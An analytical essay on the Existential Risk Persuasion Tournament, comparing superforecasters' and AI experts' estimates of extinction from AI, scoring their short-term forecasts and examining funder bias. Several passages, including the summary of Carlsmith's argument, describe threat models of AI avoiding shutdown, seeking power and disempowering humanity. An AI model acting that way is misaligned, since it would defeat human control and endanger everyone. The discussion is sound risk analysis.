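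A bigger problem with the comparison is that the tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, while the later survey asked about human extinction in a world with AGI and didn't mention the cause. The full groups had already put extinction from all causes at 1% and 6%, the same numbers they now gave for a world with AGI. Most respondents presumably had AI in mind, but the wording could still explain much, or perhaps all, of the increase.

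The superforecasters' other answers give some support to this suspicion. Their median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2060. If a typical superforecaster gives AGI at least even odds by 2070, and thinks it would then have a 1% chance of killing everyone by 2100, the overall risk from AI should be at least 0.5%, but the same people had estimated 0.225%. The two definitions of advanced AI differ, which may explain some of the gap, but the conditional estimates are too unreliable to show that superforecasters would be much more worried if they expected AGI sooner.

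### Why they disagreed

FRI's staff condensed the participants' millions of words into a list of arguments for higher and lower estimates. The list doesn't record which group made each argument, but superforecasters were mostly on the low side and AI experts on the high side.

Some participants argued for low risk estimates on the grounds that advanced AI would come late or never. Developers had been improving their models by adding computing power and data, and the gains had followed regular patterns known as scaling laws. The skeptics doubted that these patterns would hold, and some thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. They also pointed out that enthusiasts' earlier bold predictions of AGI had been wrong. The other side replied that recent progress had been faster than experts predicted and showed no clear sign of slowing. Both sides relied on evidence available in October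 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Most superforecasters expected advanced AI this century, so timing explains only part of their disagreement with the AI experts about risk. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the median date was 2046 for the AI experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. The groups' forecasts for when an AI system would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers were 2038 and 2050. They differed much more on what AI would do to the world. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the global economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Someone who expects society to absorb even very capable AI gradually, with regulators keeping pace, will expect fewer disasters from it.

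The skeptics also emphasized how hard it would be to kill everyone. People live in remote places, and one team noted that the Sahara alone has about two million inhabitants. An AI would gain little by hunting down the last small communities, and the world's armed forces would resist long before then. In reply, the worried participants listed possible weapons, including engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, tiny self-replicating machines and attacks on supply chains. They added that an AI might not need to hunt anyone, because it could use up resources that people need to survive or alter the environment for its own purposes, for example by cooling the planet.

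This is a good reason to consider extinction much less likely than catastrophe, and both groups did. But it does little to explain why the superforecasters' extinction estimate was an eighth of the experts', because the two groups gave similar odds that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction.

The rest of the argument was about motives and control. Skeptics said that AI systems would have no ill intent, that people would see the danger of putting them in charge of critical systems, and that research on making AI safe was growing. The other side answered that AI could be dangerous without ill intent, because a system pursuing almost any goal might try to stop people from shutting it down. They said companies and governments would be tempted to hand over control anyway for the sake of efficiency. They also thought that safety research was falling behind, and that if AI improved suddenly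 there might be only a few chances to make it safe. Participants couldn't settle any of this with the evidence of 2022, so they had to rely on their general sense of how well institutions cope with new dangers. That may be why those who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to do the same for pathogens and nuclear weapons.

### Few minds changed

Karger and colleagues write in their journal article that neither side materially moved the other, which is a little too strong for AI. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% in the first stage to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but in relative terms it shrank only from a factor of 12 to a factor of eight. Karger doesn't put much weight on the change. It passes the usual test of statistical significance only if one treats the forecasts as independent,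 and the news at the time may have caused it. Both medians fell, so if the funders or organizers had hoped that discussion would spread alarm, they did not get that result.

Karger, who followed the discussion as it happened, told Rodriguez and Harris that some exchanges were excellent while others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand." Sometimes an expert would cite Ord's book and a superforecaster would ask why anyone should trust one random philosopher.

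Several participants described their experience in comments on FRI's announcement. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time the details were forgotten. This person's teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" whose notes often seemed hasty. Another wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth, and doubted that comment threads could handle such complex topics. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. The journal article, as quoted in *Deep Analysis*, concedes that the organizers may have been wrong not to keep participants anonymous after the first stage, since people find it easier to change their minds in private.

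Better conditions might not have helped much. FRI later brought together 22 people from two camps, one putting the risk from AI at about 25% and the other at 0.1%, and had them study each other's arguments for perhaps 50 to 100 hours each. By the end they understood one another well but had barely converged. The camps were closer on other questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The worried camp gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes, including extinction, over the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. Many of the skeptics seem to have thought the danger was real but distant.

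Participants also agreed more on priorities than on probabilities. In surveys before and after the tournament, the organizers asked them to divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and a hypothetical $50 billion among the different risks. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share on every question in both surveys, except that superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk in the later survey. That question assumed a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks, so they may have favored AI for extra money because they thought other people were neglecting it. Either way, forecasters who put extinction from AI at only 0.38% still wanted to spend more on preventing it, as the worried funders did.

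### How much weight the numbers can bear

Karger acknowledges that FRI used a convenience sample. The organizers wrote to people at universities, companies and think tanks, asked their contacts to publicize the tournament, and picked experts from more than 500 applicants. The experts they chose were younger than the word "expert" suggests, and many had ties to effective altruism. It is hard to say whether this selection raised or lowered the estimates. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the risks to join. But three superforecasters told him they weren't interested because they thought the experts were wrong, so the superforecasters who did take part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

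The 51% dropout rate among experts seriously weakens any claim about persuasion, because nobody knows how the missing half would have responded. It weakens the final medians less. These must include people who left early, since the table has 88 superforecasters and only 72 finished. Karger believes that those who left wouldn't have changed their minds much, which is plausible but impossible to check.

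FRI also asked several hundred members of the public about the same risks, recruiting them through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI, roughly between those of the superforecasters and the experts. FRI then returned to the same people, showed them eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X." The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

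Some of the fall is probably an artifact of the new method. When FRI removed the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest number that remained, so they may have meant "extremely unlikely" rather than a specific probability. But percentages can also make estimates too high, because people mostly see them in the range from 1 to 99. Karger mentions Lina Khan, who, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a *New York Times* podcast that she was an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at around 15%.

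Examples can also improve estimates. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that lightning kills about one in 300,000, she raised her guess to one in 70,000. The actual figure is around one in 50,000.

As of September 2024, FRI had not tried the new wording on superforecasters or experts. In a comment on the announcement, an FRI employee guessed that it would affect them less than the public, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another reader replied that the effect could still be large. If the new wording lowered the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of only a thousand, 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000. The tournament's wording could therefore have inflated both groups' estimates by much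 more than the groups disagreed with each other. There is no sign that FRI chose percentages to inflate the estimates. Percentages are the standard format, and FRI published the finding that casts doubt on them.

The Unjournal (2024), an organization that commissions public reviews of research, published two evaluations of FRI's working paper that summer. *Deep Analysis* lists criticisms that include the lack of training for participants, possible bias from dropout, anchoring on the earlier forecasts that participants saw, and confidence intervals that failed to capture the uncertainty. FRI's intervals describe how much a median might change with a different sample of similar people, but not how unsure each person was. If a hundred forecasters all said 1%, while each thought the true figure could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%, the interval would have zero width. The journal version came with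 public data but kept the same statistical approach, and FRI's researchers didn't reply to the evaluations in writing.

Even a perfectly run tournament would not have settled which group to trust. The superforecasters have a track record only on short-range questions, while AI experts know more about the technology, which Karger thinks could matter more when a field is changing quickly. He also warns against choosing a midpoint between the two groups' estimates, because the truth could lie outside the range of both. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

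## How the tournament's short-term forecasts have turned out

FRI released its review of the forecasts in September 2025, with a summary titled *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had resolved, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The two groups tied overall, but the superforecasters did noticeably worse on the AI benchmarks because they expected much less progress than there was.

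### Equal scores, opposite mistakes

FRI measured the gaps between groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had nearly identical scores. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and the gap was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, equivalent to a drop from the 50th percentile to about the 3rd.

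Beating the public was easy, but individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. FRI attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Cautious forecasts score well on such questions, which therefore reveal little about who can foresee a sudden change.

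Even the median forecast didn't beat the trend formula, but it was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. That is mildly reassuring about the 0.38% and 3% estimates, which are also medians. However, taking the median cancels out only the errors that people don't share, and on some subjects nearly everyone erred in the same direction.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 tons and the experts 600,000.

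On AI, the experts again expected faster change, and this time their forecasts were closer to the actual results. Specialists may tend to expect a lot from their own fields, which would make their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green hydrogen. So the AI experts' better record on AI doesn't prove that they have better judgment in general.

### What they missed about AI

FRI reported results for four tests of AI. MATH uses problems from high school mathematics competitions, MMLU uses multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY uses questions about long passages of text. The fourth test was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI achieved.

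| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The last column contains likelihood ratios. The four results are far from independent, since they all came from language models improving faster than people expected. If we treat them as a single surprise, the evidence favors the experts' view of AI progress by only two or three to one. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios, which would give about 65 to 1. The truth is probably closer to the lower figure. The experts also did poorly on the Olympiad question, giving the actual result less than one chance in eleven.

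Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress in a separate contest on AI benchmarks, which the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, they underestimated it by the widest margins. Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated. By the second year the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters' were still too low.

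The tournament's forecasts of the inputs to AI also soon proved wrong. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* compares them with the assumptions of Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher who had modeled when developers could afford enough computing power to train an AI that transforms the economy. Cotra and the superforecasters had both already misjudged how much computing a dollar would buy, but Cotra was closer, and the actual figure fell outside the superforecasters' 90% range. The superforecasters' forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 had also been wrong. The model's results depend heavily on these inputs. Its median date for transformative AI was around 2090 with the superforecasters' numbers, while Cotra's own median was 2050 in 2020 and 2040 by 2022.

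### The record in 2026

The pattern continued after ChatGPT had made language models widely known. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Many of these forecasts came from FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of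 2026, again well above average, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity in the effective altruism movement, and argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. He also picked the forecasts to discuss, so a skeptic could fairly want someone else to do the scoring. But the misses are large and easy to check, and Todd includes his own. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by December 2027. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and by Todd's account it seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems that September. The median forecast for that sort of result, among more than 1,000 AI researchers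 surveyed in December 2024, was about 2054.

The most bullish quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030, according to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

Some other groups came much closer. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median survey respondent predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The same respondents underestimated AI's score on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 percentage points. So it was possible to foresee the pace of progress, at least a year ahead.

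*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, overestimated how fast AI would progress that year. It describes AI reaching superintelligence within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. Both had helped write the scenario, so they were grading their own work. Even so, a forecast that many people considered wild was off by about a third, while the superforecasters had put the odds against the Olympiad result at more than 40 to 1.

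Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. This fits the superforecasters' belief that society would absorb AI gradually, but it doesn't favor them over the experts, since hardly anyone had predicted an economic upheaval this early.

### Do accurate forecasters worry less?

FRI sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100, including extinction. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

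This result is weak and doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless here, because participants' scores were close together, many of the questions rewarded assuming no change, and few concerned AI. A real relationship could easily go undetected in such data. But the result does undermine the common argument that we should believe the 0.38% estimate because it came from the better forecasters. The group that gave that estimate wasn't more accurate in this tournament, and the participants who were more accurate didn't systematically give lower estimates.

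The correlation may be missing partly because the two camps disagreed less about the near future. Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. They suspect that people look for confirming evidence more freely when they won't live to be embarrassed by the result. A more charitable explanation is that these participants expected the danger to come late. Either way, questions that both camps answered similarly can't show which camp was right.

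Other skilled forecasters have given much higher estimates. A commenter on the FRI summary pointed to Samotsvety, a team known for its success in forecasting competitions. Thirteen of its members put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe. The comparison with the tournament is loose because a takeover need not kill 10% of humanity, let alone everyone, but this difference in definitions probably doesn't explain the whole gap. AI systems can't yet settle the disagreement because they have no track record on extinction either, though several have now caught up with superforecasters, according to FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

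The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, that would be a much more serious failure for the superforecasters than anything in the first 38 questions, though it still wouldn't show whether AGI kills people.

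### What faster progress does to the 0.38%

The superforecasters' low estimate of the risk rested partly on their belief that advanced AI would come late. In the survey after the tournament, they gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. This largely reconciles their low estimate with their median date of 2060 for "advanced AI". That date was for a system that passes a list of tests, apparently a lower bar than the survey's definition of AGI.

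With the 13%, the survey answers fit together. The respondents put the risk of extinction at 1% if AGI arrives by 2070, and their overall estimate for AI was 0.225%. To match that total, the risk without AGI by 2070 must be about 0.11%:

0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × 0.11% ≈ 0.225%

Now suppose that the recent surprises persuade these people to raise the chance of AGI by 2070 from 13% to 90%, and that they change nothing else:

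0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 0.11% ≈ 0.91%

The estimate quadruples but remains below the 2% that AI experts gave in the same comparison. Even certainty about AGI would raise it only to 1%. (This is a rough guide, because medians don't strictly combine this way and the 1% covered extinction from any cause.)

The superforecasters' 1% might rise, however, if AGI arrived early. It covers cases in which AGI arrives as late as 2070, which would leave 30 years for something to go wrong before 2100, compared with 70 years if AGI arrived in 2030. The superforecasters evidently thought the extra time mattered, since they raised their estimate to 3% for the period to 2200. By that reasoning, very early AGI might justify an estimate between 1% and 3% by 2100, which would be close to the experts' estimate but not to Ord's one in ten.

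The failed forecasts also weaken an argument the skeptics had made for late arrival. One team wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism" and that people should discount their predictions. Since then, most of the errors have been underestimates of AI progress.

No resolved question tests extinction, so the results barely affect the arguments about how hard it would be to kill everyone. One team compared people in remote places to raccoons, which an AGI would have no reason to exterminate. Another imagined an AI that removes oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, and kills everyone as a side effect. A gold medal in mathematics or $100 billion in revenue does little to show which team is right. The experts accepted much of the skeptics' case that killing everyone would be hard, since both groups thought that most AI catastrophes would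 leave survivors.

So the superforecasters' own assumptions now appear to imply a risk above 0.38%. Whether the actual risk is also above 0.38% depends on how accurate their 1% is, which nobody has been able to check.

### A wrong estimate can still be an unwelcome one

The accuracy of these forecasts doesn't settle whether a funder worried about AI risk tolerated the tournament's result. Suppose a newspaper's owner supports a political party, and the paper prints a poll that shows the party losing badly. If the party then wins, the poll was wrong, but the owner still let the paper print it.

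The same goes for FRI and Open Philanthropy. In July 2023 no funder, whether it suppressed unwelcome results or tolerated them, knew if the true risk was 0.38% or 10%. A funder could act only on what it believed and on how much trouble it expected the number to cause, so later news about AI can't change the likelihood ratio. For the same reason, the field's defenders won't have a stronger case on this point if the superforecasters turn out to be right.

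What the funder thought of the forecasts at the time matters. By July 2023, OpenAI had released GPT-4, some of the tournament's AI forecasts had already failed, and Steinhardt's contest had shown superforecasters falling behind. A worried reader could therefore dismiss the 0.38% estimate as the opinion of people who didn't follow AI closely. The easier the estimate was to dismiss, the easier it was for a funder to tolerate, and the weaker its publication is as evidence about funder bias.

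The direction of the errors is harder for the critics to explain. If funding had biased this research toward alarm, we might expect its forecasts of AI progress to be too high, but they were too low on all four benchmarks. This is only modest evidence against bias, because predicting a test score is very different from predicting a catastrophe, and the superforecasters also underestimated progress in Steinhardt's contest.

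FRI had fixed the questions in 2022 and promised bonuses for accuracy on some of them, so it had to score the answers whatever they showed. This weakens the possible objection that the 2025 review suited Open Philanthropy by making FRI's best-known low estimate look less credible. FRI also reported that accurate forecasters were no more worried about AI than inaccurate ones, a finding that a funder seeking to raise alarm would be unlikely to want.

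## How the funder's staff rated AI risk and responded to the low estimates

Several Open Philanthropy employees had published estimates of AI risk by July 2023, all far above the superforecasters' 0.38%. But they were mostly estimating a broader outcome than extinction, and some were assuming that AGI would arrive. Outside the tournament, another panel of superforecasters answered a question almost identical to one that staff had answered. Its estimate of 6% was at the low end of the staff's range of about 5% to 50%. Open Philanthropy paid for that panel, which also reviewed a report by one of the funder's employees, so the review is a more direct test than the tournament of how the funder treats unwelcome estimates.

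### What staff had said in public

The most detailed estimate came from Joseph Carlsmith, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated a chance of about 5% that AI systems would take power from humanity by 2070 and cause an existential catastrophe. He borrowed the term "existential catastrophe" from Ord and used it loosely for any event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilization. In May 2022, a month before the tournament began, he raised the figure to more than 10%. The report was part of an Open Philanthropy project, and Bergal, Muehlhauser, Cotra and the organization's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, commented on drafts. However, when Carlsmith posted it online as *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said it gave his personal views, not the institution's.

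Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, told Carlsmith that 5% was too low. Bensinger also surveyed people in the field in 2021, asking how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Four Open Philanthropy employees answered 50%, 50%, 35% and 6%. Bensinger warned that four people might not be representative.

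Karnofsky's view is less clear. Scott Alexander's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), which collects estimates of the risk of human extinction, lists him at 50% "on a somewhat related question." Because the figure is secondhand and the question isn't specified, it is of little use for comparison.

Cotra's best-known numbers are about when transformative AI will arrive, not how likely it is to end badly. But in July 2022 she argued that the easiest path to such AI would probably lead to an AI takeover unless developers took specific countermeasures. Someone who expects developers to take those countermeasures could accept her argument and still think the overall risk is low. In 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on accidentally teaching AI to deceive us*, recorded in March 2023, she said she was one of relatively few people at Open Philanthropy who worked on AI full-time.

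The broadest public evidence of staff opinion came from a contest that Open Philanthropy launched the same month. Its stated goal was to find new considerations that could change the organization's views on AI timelines and risk (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). The judges were anonymous employees from the global health and long-term sides of the organization. Before anyone entered, the organizers published the range of the judges' estimates. The judges put the chance of AGI arriving by 2043 at between 10% and 45%. If it arrived by 2070, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of it at between 5% and 50%.

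| Who | When | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | April 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | About 5% |
| Carlsmith | May 2022 | Same | 2070 | More than 10% |
| Four employees | 2021 | Future drastically less valuable because of AI | None | 6% to 50% |
| Contest judges | March 2023 | Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | None | About 5% to 50% |
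| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | October 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |

The staff clearly disagreed. A judge who gave 5% was assuming AGI by 2070 and would otherwise have given a lower number. If this judge thought AGI had a 60% chance of arriving by then, the risk from those cases would be 3%, the same number the tournament's AI experts gave for extinction. For a colleague who gave 50% and had the same timeline, it would be 30%. It therefore makes little sense to speak of "the funder's estimate," and some employees must have welcomed the tournament much less than others did.

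Carlsmith also gave some support to the critics' claim that funders choose people who already agree with them. He wrote that the friends and colleagues he talked to most about AI risk were "heavily selected for being concerned" about it, and he expected this to distort his thinking in ways that would be hard to correct. In a footnote, he said the same selection applied to him, since he had chosen to work on existential risk at Open Philanthropy.

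### From Carlsmith's 5% to the tournament's question

Carlsmith reached his total by multiplying six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier premises are true. By 2070:

1. Developers will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that make plans, understand how to gain power and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it, such as research, hacking or military strategy (65%).
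2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some of the deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, or about six Hurricane Katrinas (65%).
5. The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
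6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%

He would have added another percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises, but he considered the numbers very unstable. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

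To answer the tournament's question, we would have to replace the sixth premise with the chance that permanent disempowerment would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. Carlsmith doesn't estimate that chance. He mentions biological weapons and attacks on food, water and air as possible means of gaining power, but he says an AI could rely mostly on peaceful ones, such as selling useful goods and services. The first five premises give a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment by 2070. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all disempowerments end in extinction. Then the risk is 5.4% × 0.5 = 2.7%, close to the AI experts' 3%. The risk would match the superforecasters' 0.38% if only about one in 14 disempowerments ended in extinction. Under Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10%, it would have to be fewer than one in 25.

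Two further adjustments would raise the number. The tournament's deadline was 30 years later, and Carlsmith says that later dates would increase his estimate. He also left out dangers that don't involve AI systems seeking power, some of which would count as extinction caused by AI. The differences between the questions could easily explain the whole gap between Carlsmith and the AI experts, but probably not the gap between him and the superforecasters. The difference between 5% and 0.38% is a poor measure of how much they really disagree, because it also reflects differences in outcome, deadline and cause.

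### Superforecasters judge the report

The FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grantmaking organization, started a project in 2022 to have superforecasters assess Carlsmith's argument. After FTX collapsed that November, Open Philanthropy took over the funding. It contracted with Good Judgment Inc., which grew out of Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. Open Philanthropy lists the contract at $231,000, slightly more than the Long-Term Future Fund paid toward the tournament.

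Good Judgment recruited 21 superforecasters and classified ten of them as AI experts. Each of the 21 independently read the report, wrote a review and gave a probability for every premise. Good Judgment collected these answers in September 2022. It then put the questions on a platform where the reviewers could challenge one another and other superforecasters added their own forecasts. Everyone could update their forecasts a final time in May 2023. The table shows Carlsmith's original numbers beside the median from each round.

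| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Working alone, September 2022 | After discussion, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
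| All six, estimated directly by reviewers | About 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The final panel of superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. Multiplying the panel's medians for the first four gives about a 10% chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, compared with Carlsmith's 13.5%. They disagreed mostly about whether such damage would lead to permanent disempowerment, which Carlsmith thought was 40% likely and the superforecasters thought was 5% likely. Like many of the tournament's skeptics, the superforecasters evidently expected people to regain control after a serious failure.

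The panel also gave only a 40% chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith objected that this was largely an ethical question, so he saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing the panel's 40% with his 95% raises the product of the six medians from about 0.2% to about 0.5%, so this objection accounts for only a small part of the disagreement.

The totals are unreliable. Between the two rounds, the product of the medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, while the median of the reviewers' direct estimates rose from 0.3% to 1%. One reviewer's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 0.4%, but that reviewer put the overall risk at 15%. Carlsmith had warned in his report that breaking an argument into more steps can lower the product, because people are reluctant to give very high probabilities and may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have already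 happened. The final 1% is safer to use than the 0.2% because it comes from the reviewers' direct estimates.

The direct estimates in the first round also varied widely, from effectively zero to 15%, and five of the 21 reviewers gave at least Carlsmith's original 5%. The median was 0.15% among reviewers with AI expertise, compared with 0.35% among the eight non-experts who gave a usable number. These groups are tiny, but the result doesn't suggest that the skeptics were simply the people who knew least about AI.

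Good Judgment also asked its panel questions that closely match the contest's. The panel gave AGI a 12% chance of arriving by 2043, near the bottom of the staff judges' range of 10% to 45%, though 12% looks low after the progress of 2025 and 2026. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, the panel gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. The judges' question had no deadline but otherwise covered nearly the same outcomes. The panel therefore agreed with the least worried judges, and its estimate was far below those of the most worried.

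This panel also gave AGI a much higher chance of arriving by 2070 than the tournament's superforecasters did, 40% compared with 13%. But the two estimates used different definitions, and small changes in wording matter a lot. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that when the tournament's organizers defined transformative AI by economic growth of more than 15% in a single year, the superforecasters' estimate for 2070 dropped to 3.8%.

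### Why the review is the more direct test

Open Philanthropy had no contract for the tournament, so it had little formal power over the results. But it was the paying client for Good Judgment's reviews of an argument by its own employee, Carlsmith. By the time of the final forecasts, Carlsmith's estimate was more than ten times the panel's. Good Judgment published the results in October 2023, about five months after the last forecasts. Carlsmith publicized them himself and linked to a spreadsheet with every reviewer's numbers and to the 17 reviews whose writers had agreed to publication. A funder trying to suppress low estimates could have let the project end when FTX collapsed, or paid for it and kept the reviews private.

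Good Judgment collected the first round of estimates before Open Philanthropy took over. No public record shows whether Open Philanthropy's staff knew that the median was 0.3%. If they did, they chose to pay for more work from a panel that had already rejected their colleague's conclusion.

The design gave a worried funder another advantage. The superforecasters were reviewing a long case for concern, written by someone who believed it, using premises that he had chosen. If one-sided material were enough to produce alarming answers, this exercise should have done it. (The six-step format pushed in the other direction.)

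Carlsmith also edited the public spreadsheet of reviewers' forecasts on his own report. One reviewer had given two sets of forecasts based on different definitions, and Carlsmith averaged them. For another, he replaced several entries of 0.01% with phrases such as "well below .5%," which he thought fitted the written review better. He disclosed both changes, and neither affected the May 2023 medians, but it would have been better for Good Judgment to make them.

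The review is good evidence against suppression but much weaker evidence about selection, because Open Philanthropy commissioned it to test the opinion of someone it had already hired.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith wrote that he had moved somewhat toward the superforecasters' estimates, but not heavily, "at least thus far," and he gave no new number. The arguments in the reviews hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-range questions without arguments he found convincing. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would consider the risk lower than he did.

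The last reason can be stated exactly. Someone who reasons consistently can't expect, before seeing a result, that it will move their estimate in a particular direction on average. Suppose that Carlsmith was at 10% and thought there was an 80% chance that the panel would come in below him. Suppose also that a panel at or above his level would have raised his estimate to 14%. Then a lower panel should bring him down to 9%:

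0.80 × 9% + 0.20 × 14% = 10%

These invented numbers show how a small update can be reasonable. He accepted that if higher estimates from the panel would have made him more worried, the lower ones had to make him at least a little less worried. He also counted the tournament, financial markets and the expectations of academic economists as reasons to trust his own analysis less.

His reasoning is weaker because he hadn't recorded his expectations in advance. He thought he would have considered lower numbers more likely, but hindsight could have shaped that belief. He also conceded that good forecasters may excel mainly at weighing familiar considerations, a skill that might not show in their written arguments. If so, the fact that the reviews didn't persuade him is weak evidence against the forecasters' numbers.

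### How staff used the tournament

Open Philanthropy's staff were responding to the tournament before its results were public. In April and May 2023, FRI ran a follow-up that *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes as an attempt to understand the disagreements the tournament had revealed. The worried side had 11 domain experts, and the skeptical side had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff and others in the effective altruism movement suggested the worried experts. At least some staff must therefore have known by that spring that the tournament had produced a large disagreement about AI, even if they hadn't seen every number.

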